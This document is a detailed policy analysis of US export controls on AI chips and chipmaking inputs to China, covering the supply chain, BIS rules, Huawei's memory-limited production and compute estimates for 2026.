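# How the United States can use China's shortages of AI chips, talent and data, and what each option costs

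## What Chinese AI developers need and what the United States controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted what American companies, and many foreign ones, may sell to Chinese AI developers. The restrictions mainly cover AI chips, the data-centre processors that train and run AI models, and the machines and memory used to make them. China's government has planned since 2014 to lead the world in every part of the semiconductor industry by 2030. It has not reached that goal, and as long as Chinese firms need foreign chips and tools, the United States has some influence over how fast they can build AI. American officials, companies and analysts disagree about how to use that influence.

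### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its day, such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. To make one, a developer runs a vast amount of data through thousands of chips, adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The developer needs more chips to run the finished model for customers. It also needs skilled people, data, electricity and money in addition to the computing power ("compute") that chips provide. The United States has much more influence over some of these than others.

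Electricity comes from a country's own grid, which no American rule controls. Money is only slightly easier for the United States to withhold. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, so developers without large funds soon drop out. A 2023 US executive order restricts certain US investments in Chinese AI and advanced chips, but Chinese firms can raise capital at home. The memory maker CXMT reportedly raised $8.6 billion when it listed in Shanghai in July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026).

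Much of the data is text and code that anyone can collect from the internet. A more contentious source is other developers' models. In a process called distillation, a developer puts questions to a stronger model and trains its own on the answers. American AI firms and officials accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale without permission. Skilled workers can change countries and employers, but export law covers part of what they know. An American firm that shares controlled technology with a Chinese national inside the United States makes a "deemed export" under that law.

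The remaining input is compute. Christian Chung, a former US intelligence officer, writes in *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race* that advanced chips, and the tools for designing and making them, are arguably the most critical input. He estimates that the United States owns roughly ten times as many advanced AI chips as China. Governments can also control chips, because they are physical objects that only a handful of companies make.

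### One chip from design to data centre

Nvidia's H200 shows how many countries have a hand in a single chip.

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs AI chips. Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated, exposing bottlenecks* (2025) reports that the United States accounts for 51% of the world's chip design and 68% of the design software and licensed circuit designs that designers rely on. China also has capable designers, including Huawei, which designs the Ascend chips, but it has more difficulty getting their designs made.

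Foundries are factories that make chips to other firms' designs. The H200 is made by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The industry labels each generation of chips in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer and generally more powerful chips. According to MacroPolo, TSMC makes 90% of the world's most advanced chips, only TSMC and Samsung can produce chips at 5 nanometres and below at scale, and China's leading foundry, SMIC, had reached only 7 nanometres. Foundries depend on equipment suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Each machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to make. According to Evertiq, American firms hold 47% of the overall market for chipmaking equipment.

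The H200 also depends on 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies make nearly all HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 HBM accounted for about two-thirds of what the four leading American chip designers spent on components.

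TSMC then joins the processor and memory by setting them side by side on a thin sheet of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. China has a quarter of the world packaging market overall, by MacroPolo's figures, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes TSMC as essentially in control of this method. TSMC's plant in Phoenix now produces wafers for Blackwell, Nvidia's generation after the H200, but as of July 2026 the chips still went to Taiwan for packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*.

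Finally, companies such as Supermicro (American) and Lenovo (Chinese-controlled) supply data centres with the chips and other equipment. The United States leads here too, by Chung's tenfold margin. But customers can use a data centre remotely, and Chinese firms have rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia that they could not lawfully have bought for use in China.

The United States is strongest in design, software, some of the machines and data centres, while Taiwan and South Korea do most of the manufacturing. Chung counts Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as part of a US-led coalition that controls virtually every critical point in the supply chain. That may be an overstatement, since the Congressional Research Service notes that Dutch and Japanese controls differ from American ones, and that neither country generally requires a further licence when a buyer re-exports the goods.

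### The law behind the controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the President to regulate exports of technology and assigns most of this work to the Commerce Department. Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules, keeps a list of controlled items and investigates violations. A company that wants to export a controlled item to a restricted destination must apply to BIS for a licence. BIS reviews some applications under a presumption of denial, which means it refuses them unless there is a special reason not to, and reviews others case by case, weighing each on its facts.

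BIS can also restrict sales to particular buyers. Its Entity List names foreign organisations that the government believes are, or could become, involved in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy, and exporters need a licence to supply them. Huawei and SMIC are both on the list. It covers only the organisations it names, so companies can evade it by restructuring or buying through others.

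US controls reach factories in Taiwan and South Korea through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with US technology. BIS used the rule in 2020 to stop foundries anywhere from making chips for Huawei with American software or equipment, and has since extended it to advanced computing chips and chipmaking tools. The rule still depends on enforcement, and Huawei got around it by having other design firms order Ascend chips from TSMC.

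The chip rules often refer to "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The 2023 licence requirement for advanced chips covers companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau wherever they operate, so it covers a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore. BIS reaffirmed this on May 31, 2026, after the collapse of another rule had left room for doubt (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026).

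### US policy since 2022

These are the main turns, most of them from the Congressional Research Service's chronology:

| Date | What the government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS required licences for advanced AI chips, and for chipmaking equipment for certain uses, going to China. |
| October 2023 | BIS caught the chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fall just under the 2022 limits. |
| December 2024 | BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools, and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List. |
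| January 2025 | BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and for the parameters of the most advanced closed AI models. |
| May 2025 | Commerce announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to comply. |
| January 2026 | BIS moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for sale to China. |
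| November 2026 | BIS required licences for chips bound for data centres that rent substantial compute to Chinese firms, added licence requirements for five more countries, and formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. |

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the whole four-year period as one of expanding controls, "albeit in fits and starts". That description is fair for the period as a whole, but less so for May 2025 to November 2026, when the government loosened some controls and tightened others. Throughout those eighteen months, the Diffusion Rule stayed on the books, but the government did not enforce it. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release announcing non-enforcement was itself a rule that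 Commerce had to submit to Congress.

Quick reversals are easy because the Act lets BIS change its rules without advance notice or public comment, according to the January 2026 rule (Federal Register 2026). That rule and the November rule each took effect on the day of publication. Rivalry inside the government also contributes to reversals. In its press release on the November rule, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed it, which is unusual for an agency to announce about its own regulation.

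### What a policymaker may want

Some officials want above all to keep American technology out of Chinese weapons and intelligence work, so they care most about who the buyer is. But China's policy of "military-civil fusion" deliberately puts commercial advances to military use, which makes civilian and military customers harder to distinguish. BIS has also had trouble inspecting licensed buyers in China.

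Keeping a lead in AI is a wider aim, because even a chip used to run a shopping site adds to China's total. When the November rule came out, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race", in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Chung wants policy to preserve the gap in chip production itself.

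Others would accept a delay. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and wants the government to pair narrow restrictions with sustained investment at home. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Anthropic and many advocates of tight controls see delay as more urgent. They think AI systems may soon be able to build their own successors without human help, and that the United States can risk slowing its own work for safety's sake only if China slows down too. The value of a delay depends on whether they are right. A year matters far more if the first country to reach that point gains a decisive advantage than if the effects arrive gradually.

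Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his allies argue that tighter controls speed up China's push for self-reliance and waste the chance to keep it dependent on American compute. Customers that have built their software around Nvidia's chips find it costly to switch, and Huawei loses those sales. Chung replies that a chip, once sold, stays in a Chinese data centre beyond American control, and that Beijing will pursue its own production whatever the United States sells. He would rather have American cloud companies lease compute to Chinese customers, because a lease can be ended. The timing partly supports him, since China's plan for a domestic chip industry predates the October 2022 controls by eight years.

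The last aim is to have something to trade. In November 2025 BIS suspended for a year a new rule that applied Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, and China suspended a new set of export controls in return. BIS has since extended its suspension to January 10, 2027. Some former officials object that past governments refused to bargain over national security decisions. Chung makes the more practical argument that China can keep quietly building its system of rare-earth controls during the truce, while front companies multiply because the U.S. rule is suspended.

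Rhodium estimates that if Washington takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies, the compute installed in the United States in 2030 would be three to five times what Chinese firms have available. Under strict enforcement, it would be five to seventeen times. The ranges meet at five because the ratio depends heavily on how many chips China learns to make itself, which American sales policy only partly determines.

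The aims can conflict in individual licensing decisions. An official who wants China to depend on American technology should approve the sale of H200s to Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, because orders from such a large cloud operator would otherwise help Huawei. But an official who wants to deny military use should refuse the sale, because the US government has determined that Alibaba has ties to the Chinese military. No licence condition fully satisfies both officials while BIS struggles to check what happens to the chips after delivery.

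BIS had reportedly cleared ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, to buy H200s by May 2026, and the US government approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, some of them to companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed firms, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). These approvals have so far created little Chinese dependence on US chips. China now runs its own approval process for imported chips, and in November 2026 an estimated 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter.

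## Finding which shortage limits Chinese AI most

A restriction slows Chinese AI developers most when it falls on their binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits total output. Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, combines two pieces of processor silicon, called logic dies, with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Suppose Huawei has enough logic dies for five million chips but only enough memory for 250,000. Memory is then the binding constraint, because Huawei could make another chip with every eight extra stacks, but none with extra logic dies alone.

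### How to identify the binding constraint

An analyst needs three estimates for each input: how much of it Chinese firms can get, how much they need per unit of output, and how long they would take to replace it. Dividing the supply by the amount needed per unit gives the most output that input would allow, and the input with the lowest limit determines total output. Huawei, for example, can make no more chips than the lowest limit across all its inputs.

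How long a restriction can keep working depends on how quickly Chinese firms can work around the shortage. They can make the scarce input in China or redesign the product to need less of it, and Huawei is trying both with memory. When one shortage eases, another becomes the main limit, so analysts have to repeat the assessment every year or so.

Prices are a rough check on which shortage is worst, because buyers bid up whatever is scarce. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that by the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. Huawei and three other Chinese chip designers had raised prices by 20% to 50% because memory cost more, according to ServerNews' *Китайская CXMT начнёт производство передовой памяти HBM3E* (2026), a Russian summary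 of Reuters reporting. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith says that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described compute shortages. Executives may exaggerate a shortage to win import permits, but that would not explain the rise in server prices.

### Chips produced times performance per chip

The compute a company produces in a year is the number of chips it makes multiplied by the performance of each chip. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a study that calculated this output for Huawei and Nvidia, using Huawei as a stand-in for China's whole effort to make its own AI chips. The study measured performance in "H100-equivalents", a chip's peak calculation rate divided by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022.

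Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026 are 1.5 million chips from Huawei and 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips add up to 880,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.6 each, and Nvidia's to 23 million, or about 3.9 each. Huawei would therefore make about a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the computing power, for less than 4% of Nvidia's total. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the share reaches only 6%.

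Huawei does not publish its production figures, so Epoch AI worked backwards from the memory that Huawei could obtain:

| Chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Where the memory comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM left from a 2024 stockpile or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC |
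| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

The total agrees with a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends, but this is weaker support than it looks because half of the total, the 750,000 950PRs, also comes from press reporting on Huawei's plans. The smuggling figures have even weaker support. Epoch AI inferred them from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors that allegedly sold memory into China, and calls the result highly speculative.

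The stockpile should run out during 2026, so Epoch AI also estimated what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It used forecasts of how many wafers (the silicon discs that factories cut into chips) CXMT will devote to HBM. It assumed that Huawei gets 75% of the resulting memory in 2026 and 65% by 2028, and that turning a wafer into a finished AI chip takes five months. Huawei would then make around a million H100-equivalents in 2028, compared with nearly a hundred million for Nvidia. Huawei's share could stay around 1% through that year.

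The 2026 estimate depends heavily on two timing assumptions, the five-month lag and CXMT reaching its forecast wafer numbers only at the end of each year. Together they lower Huawei's estimated output from domestic HBM by a factor of four. But the gap that year is nearly 200-fold, so Nvidia would still be about fifty times ahead without either assumption.

Even with much more memory from other sources, Huawei would remain far behind Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers supplied to it, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would still reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI also considered an optimistic case for 2030, in which China's HBM production grows 18-fold from the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia should make in 2028.

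#### Why the chips are three to four years behind

The Ascend 950, Huawei's newest AI chip, has about half the H100's peak performance, four years after the H100 began shipping. Huawei probably won't come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024, until the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. Much of the lag comes from manufacturing. SMIC, which makes Huawei's logic dies, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC fits 224 million with the process Nvidia is using for its next chips. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, and Epoch AI expects no Chinese equivalent until after 2030.

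Huawei can compensate by putting more silicon into each package, but larger dies and packages fail more often. It also plans to stack logic dies in its Ascend chips from 2030, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack denser dies two years earlier. The B300, Nvidia's best chip of 2025, is rated to perform about seven times as many calculations per second as the Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects the gap between the companies' best chips to widen to 17.5 times in 2027.

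#### What the comparison leaves out

Peak performance is only a rough guide to how useful a chip is. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so peak figures probably overstate how well its chips work in practice. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and it went back to Nvidia's chips.

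Huawei compares better with Nvidia on whole systems. It plans to link 8,192 chips into one fast network, while Nvidia links 72 in a rack. Some work suits the larger network, although distant chips share connections that can become congested. Huawei also looks stronger in memory bandwidth, the speed at which data reaches the processor. Measured by bandwidth, its output from Chinese HBM would be 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028. Many tasks in running a model depend more on bandwidth than on raw calculation, so this figure deserves as much attention as the 1%.

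Huawei has also accelerated its roadmap. The full study discusses a version that doubles performance with each of the next two Ascend generations. The study's summary, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), describes a newer one that aims for a sevenfold gain over two generations, partly by calculating with shorter, less precise numbers. Somala and Bye still expect Huawei to remain around four years behind Nvidia until 2030. A faster Ascend could raise the 1% figure, but Huawei would have to improve many times over to change the overall conclusion.

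### Why memory is the present limit

Factory space may not be the first shortage to limit Huawei's chip production. Huawei relied on TSMC for its logic dies until recently, but *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast that SMIC would have more than enough capacity to make them by the end of 2025.

They put SMIC's capacity for chips at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Millions of Ascend dies would need at most 20,000 wafers a month. The newsletter AI Central reports that SMIC plans to double its 7-nanometre capacity during 2026, a faster expansion than they forecast.

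Memory was far scarcer than logic dies. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million with unlimited memory, at least 17 times as many. Even if SMIC's real capacity were a tenth of the estimate, memory would still be the tighter limit.

China's behaviour also suggests that HBM is its most limiting shortage. In trade talks in 2025, Beijing asked Washington to loosen its controls on HBM, but did not ask for access to TSMC or for lithography machines. Chinese firms had also stockpiled 13 million foreign HBM stacks, most of them in the last months before US controls took effect.

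SemiAnalysis underestimated Huawei's ability to work around a shortage of foreign HBM. Patel and colleagues wrote that without more of it Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026, and that slower types of memory were unsuitable for leading language models. But Huawei found a use for slower memory. A model first processes the user's whole prompt, which takes a lot of calculation, and then produces the answer piece by piece, which takes a lot of memory bandwidth. Huawei designed the 950PR, which uses slower memory, for the first stage and saves its HBM for the 950DT, which handles the second. Epoch AI estimates that 990,000 of the 1.5 million Ascends for 2026 use memory that Chinese companies could supply.

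The redesign's drawback is slower data transfer, with the 950PR moving 1.6 terabytes a second compared with 4 for the 950DT. The redesign has eased the memory constraint, but recent price rises confirm that the constraint remains.

As Chinese memory improves, the weakness of Huawei's logic dies should matter more by 2028. Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei can make with Chinese HBM into two factors: how much usable HBM each company gets, and how much compute it pairs with each gigabyte. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte, for a combined gap of nearly 200 times. In 2028 the figures should be 11 and 9, for a gap of about 100 times. Controls on memory therefore have their greatest effect now, and controls on lithography machines become more important towards the end of the decade.

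### How fast China can make its own memory

CXMT is the most important company to track. It already makes a tenth of the world's ordinary computer memory by revenue, according to ServerNews, but HBM is harder to make because it requires stacking many memory dies and connecting them vertically. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports that in October 2026 CXMT planned to start producing HBM3E, the type that the H200 uses, even though as little as 20% of its chips were usable. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) gives a range of 20% to 30%, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, the market leader. At those rates, SK Hynix would get 2.3 to 3.5 times as many working chips as CXMT from the same number made.

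A company that could buy enough HBM elsewhere would have little reason to start production on those terms. In tests, the memory performed about as well as SK Hynix's HBM3, one step below HBM3E, according to ServerNews. That should be enough for the 950DT, which Epoch AI estimates needs at least HBM3-class memory. SK Hynix expects HBM4, the generation after HBM3E, to become its main HBM product by the end of 2026.

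Reports differ on how far CXMT has got with HBM3E. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* says small-scale production has already begun, while the Reuters report said it would start within two months. They may differ only in what they count as production. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* calls this stage "risk production", the industry's term for an early run made before a process is fully proven, and puts mass production in 2027 at the earliest.

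Estimates of quantity are further apart. SemiAnalysis estimates 2 million stacks for 2026, which would hold about 32 million gigabytes if each stack holds 16 gigabytes. Epoch AI estimates 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM, which would need about 23 million gigabytes, in roughly a million larger stacks. Epoch AI's figure is lower partly because it counts only Huawei's share and excludes memory not yet in finished chips.

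Forecasts beyond 2026 depend on both wafers and yields. In SemiAnalysis's later figures, which Epoch AI uses, CXMT devotes 30,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. If CXMT reaches those volumes but still discards three-quarters of its chips, it will get little more than a third of the memory it would get with SK Hynix's yields. Evidence of CXMT's yields in 2027 will therefore be a better guide to how long the memory shortage can last than any announcement of new factories.

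### How much compute China is getting in 2026

Besides using Huawei's chips, Chinese developers buy American chips, smuggle them and rent them abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total from all these sources at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about an eighth of the world total.

ChinaTalk also published a separate estimate based on demand, which reached the same 2.8 million. The match is not strong confirmation, because the second figure depends on how heavily the chips are used. The estimate is based on a finding that Chinese AI services and training need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, and on an assumption that the fleet as a whole runs at 20% of capacity. At 40%, the answer would be 1.4 million, below the first estimate's range.

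Before the summer of 2026, the analyst Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire new chips equivalent to about 320,000 B300s during the year, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected about 60% to be legally imported H200s, 25% to be Huawei Ascends made in China, and the rest to be smuggled chips and Ascends illegally made abroad through proxies. He left out rented chips, which is a large omission when estimating what developers can use, because ByteDance's biggest rented cluster, in Southeast Asia, might alone reach 250,000 B300-equivalents.

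The H200 assumption has not held up well. A B300 does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit calculations per second as an H200, so Grunewald's 60% share implies imports of roughly 440,000 H200s. In April the US commerce secretary confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China, according to AI Central. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported that the first deliveries came in August and that most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter to October 25, and stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

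At an assumed price of $25,000 each, $2.4 billion buys 96,000 H200s, or about 42,000 B300-equivalents. Grunewald had expected 192,000 B300-equivalents. Beijing was reportedly willing to approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, and even 200,000 would be less than half of his figure. If everything else in the forecast were right, China would end the year with 170,000 to 215,000 B300-equivalents, which is inside his interval but near the bottom.

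Beijing's import approvals held the numbers down more than US licensing did. The estimate of 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue of $2.4 billion, which would be only $4,000 per chip. Nvidia may have booked some of the sales in other quarters, or the estimate, which AsiaOne attributes to two unnamed people, may be too high. If Chinese firms already own those chips, counting them as acquired adds about 260,000 B300-equivalents and makes the forecast too low.

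The forecast may also have underestimated Chinese production. Its 25% share for Huawei comes to 80,000 B300-equivalents, which is within the range of 62,000 to 160,000 that Feith cites from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. But Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 H100-equivalents converts to about 380,000 B300-equivalents, more than Grunewald expected from all sources. Much of the disagreement could come from which chips each analyst counts. The 950DTs, which have HBM, alone amount to about 70,000 B300-equivalents. Epoch AI's higher total comes mainly from 950PRs, which have slower memory, and 910Cs built from old stockpiles.

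The forecast also leaves out another source of compute. According to AsiaOne, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that US rules allow, at list prices totalling more than $35 billion. If each card had only a twentieth of a B300's computing power, 3 million would add 150,000 B300-equivalents once Nvidia delivered them. So Grunewald's total could be about right even though its largest component was wrong. The makeup of the total matters more for policy than its size, because H200 licences increased Chinese compute in 2026 much less than he expected, and Beijing could change that at any time by letting the waiting chips in.

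### Electricity, money, people and data

Applying the same test to the other inputs suggests that none of them limits Chinese AI as much as compute does.

Electricity limits Chinese AI least. China generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024, more than twice as much as the United States. If all 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate were in China, and each drew 3 kilowatts around the clock (a generous allowance that includes cooling), they would use about 74 terawatt-hours a year, or 0.7% of the supply. Individual sites may still wait for grid connections. But cheap and plentiful power helps China work around its chip shortage, because Huawei can run more chips to make up for each one being weaker.

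Chinese firms have less money than American ones, but still more than they can spend on advanced chips. In February 2025 Alibaba said it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Amazon alone expected to spend about $200 billion in 2026, although that includes warehouses and other equipment. At Epoch AI's approximate price of $40,000 per B300, one year's share of Alibaba's plan would buy about 440,000 B300s if Alibaba spent it all on them, which is more than Grunewald expected the whole country to acquire in 2026. If the United States lifted its chip controls entirely, money would probably become the next constraint, and American cloud companies could outbid Chinese ones.

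The United States also limits American investment in Chinese AI. Under the 2023 executive order, Treasury Department rules that took effect in January 2025 bar Americans from certain investments in Chinese companies that make advanced chips or train AI systems with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Investors must report deals involving systems trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup>. The rules exempt most purchases of publicly traded shares. In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law, expanded it, and gave the Treasury until March 2027 to issue new regulations. Supporters of the limits argue that American investors bring contacts and management experience as well as money. The argument against them is that Chinese firms can raise the money elsewhere, as CXMT did with its Shanghai listing. The limits may deny start-ups some expertise, but they are unlikely to leave companies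 the size of Alibaba or Huawei short of money.

The shortage of skilled people is harder to rank, because we can learn little from numbers about who can do the most difficult work. According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT closed part of its gap in ordinary memory by hiring engineers from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Huawei needs experienced programmers to bring its software closer to Nvidia's. Skilled people therefore affect how quickly China can replace foreign chips and memory, as well as how good its models are.

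Data probably limits Chinese developers less than talent or compute does, since much of it is public and they can generate more with existing models. The exception is the output of stronger American models, which a developer can train on, a method called distillation, to save some compute and research. Access to those models matters more to Chinese firms the longer their chip shortage lasts.

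## Deciding which AI chips may be sold to China

Selling China finished AI chips also supplies it with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is scarce in China and limits its chip production. About 600,000 H200s are reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. Each has 141 gigabytes of HBM, so together they hold about 85 million gigabytes, 2.6 times what SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to produce in 2026. The United States restricts HBM sold separately, but large sales of finished chips would undo much of the effect.

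### Five possible policies

The US government could refuse to license any advanced AI chips for sale to China, license only chips below a performance limit, cap the number sold, tax the sales, or let companies sell freely. It can also combine these policies, as it did in January 2026 with a performance limit, a cap and a tax.

Weak chips and slow connections between them are a serious handicap in training an AI model, when thousands of chips work on one job for weeks or months. They matter less for running a finished model, because a developer can split customers' requests among many small groups of chips.

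| Policy | Training models | Running models | Demand for Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all advanced chips | Developers must use Chinese, smuggled or rented chips | Capacity falls, though weaker chips can fill part of the gap | Highest |
| Performance line | Each project needs more chips, money and electricity | Little changes if the permitted chips have fast memory | High for chips better than the line allows |
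| Quantity cap | Developers can protect big projects by giving them the scarce chips | Most of the shortage falls here | High once buyers reach the cap |
| Tax | Costs rise | Costs rise, which hurts cheap services most | Slightly higher |
| Free sale | Money and Nvidia's production set the limit | Money and Nvidia's production set the limit | Lowest |

The last column assumes that Chinese companies can choose freely between American and Chinese chips. In 2026 they could not, because Huawei was unable to make enough chips and Beijing restricted imports.

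### How a performance line works

BIS measures a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of calculations per second × bit length of the numbers used

The bit length is how many binary digits the chip uses to store each number. Chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, so multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip from looking more powerful just because it uses them. If a chip can work with several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

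The H200 performs 1,979 trillion calculations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. It is half as fast with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. Under the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, BIS reviews a chip's export to China case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200's bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second, so it is below both limits.

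Nvidia's B300, from the newer Blackwell generation, fails both. It performs about 14,000 trillion calculations per second on 4-bit numbers, for a TPP of 56,000. Even if BIS counted only its 8-bit speed, about 4,500 trillion, the result would be 36,000. The manufacturers' specifications give these figures for four chips:

| Chip | Calculation | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
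| Nvidia H20 | 296 × 8 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 × 8 | 20,920 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B300 | 14,000 × 4 | 56,000 | 8,000 | No |

The MI325X, made by Nvidia's American rival AMD, falls below the TPP limit of 21,000 by less than 1%. BIS names it and the H200 as examples of chips that qualify, so it seems to have set the limit to fit products already on sale. In the published rule, BIS gives no technical argument for choosing 21,000 over, say, 15,000 or 30,000.

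#### Chips designed to fit under the line

Any fixed line gives manufacturers a target. Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if it exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the full computing power of its best chip, the H100, but had slower connections. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly trained a model on a few thousand H800s after adapting its software to the slower connections, according to Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*

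In 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed test and set new limits on TPP, some of which also depend on how much computing power a chip has for its size. Nvidia then designed the H20 with a TPP of 2,368, just under one of those limits (2,400). The H20 has only 15% of the H200's TPP but 83% of its memory bandwidth, which a limit on TPP alone does not restrict. It is therefore poor for training but good for running models. The government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025.

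The January 2026 rule also limits memory bandwidth, but the limit is well above the bandwidth of both the H20 and the H200. The rule does not limit the amount of memory or the speed of connections between chips, although exporters must report both.

#### How far permitted chips lag behind

Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the B300, the most powerful Nvidia chip available in the United States in 2025, with the best one Nvidia could sell to China. The B300 had 23.6 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. Once the government agreed to allow H200 sales, the gap shrank to 3.54 times. It would have been the same under the 2022 rule, because the H800, which Nvidia could sell to China under that rule, has the same TPP as the H200.

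The 3.54 figure is based on the B300's speed with 4-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, the gap is only about 2.3 times. The study also uses peak speeds, which chips rarely sustain. It assumes that the controls work and that no company not subject to them sells a comparable chip.

A buyer can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, so price matters too. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that a dollar spent on B300s bought 5.16 times as much TPP as a dollar spent on H20s, but only 2.57 times as much as a dollar spent on H200s. If Chinese buyers paid the full 25% US tariff on H200s, the 2.57 would rise to about 3.2. A performance threshold therefore makes Chinese AI more expensive, but only a cap on total sales limits how much computing power China can buy.

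BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) puts total Chinese orders for the RTX PRO 5500, the weaker card that US rules allow, at more than six million. Nvidia reportedly told partners that they might receive only 5% to 10% of what they wanted. At that rate, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent would get 150,000 to 300,000 of the three million cards they ordered, and the limit would come from Nvidia's factory bookings rather than from US rules.

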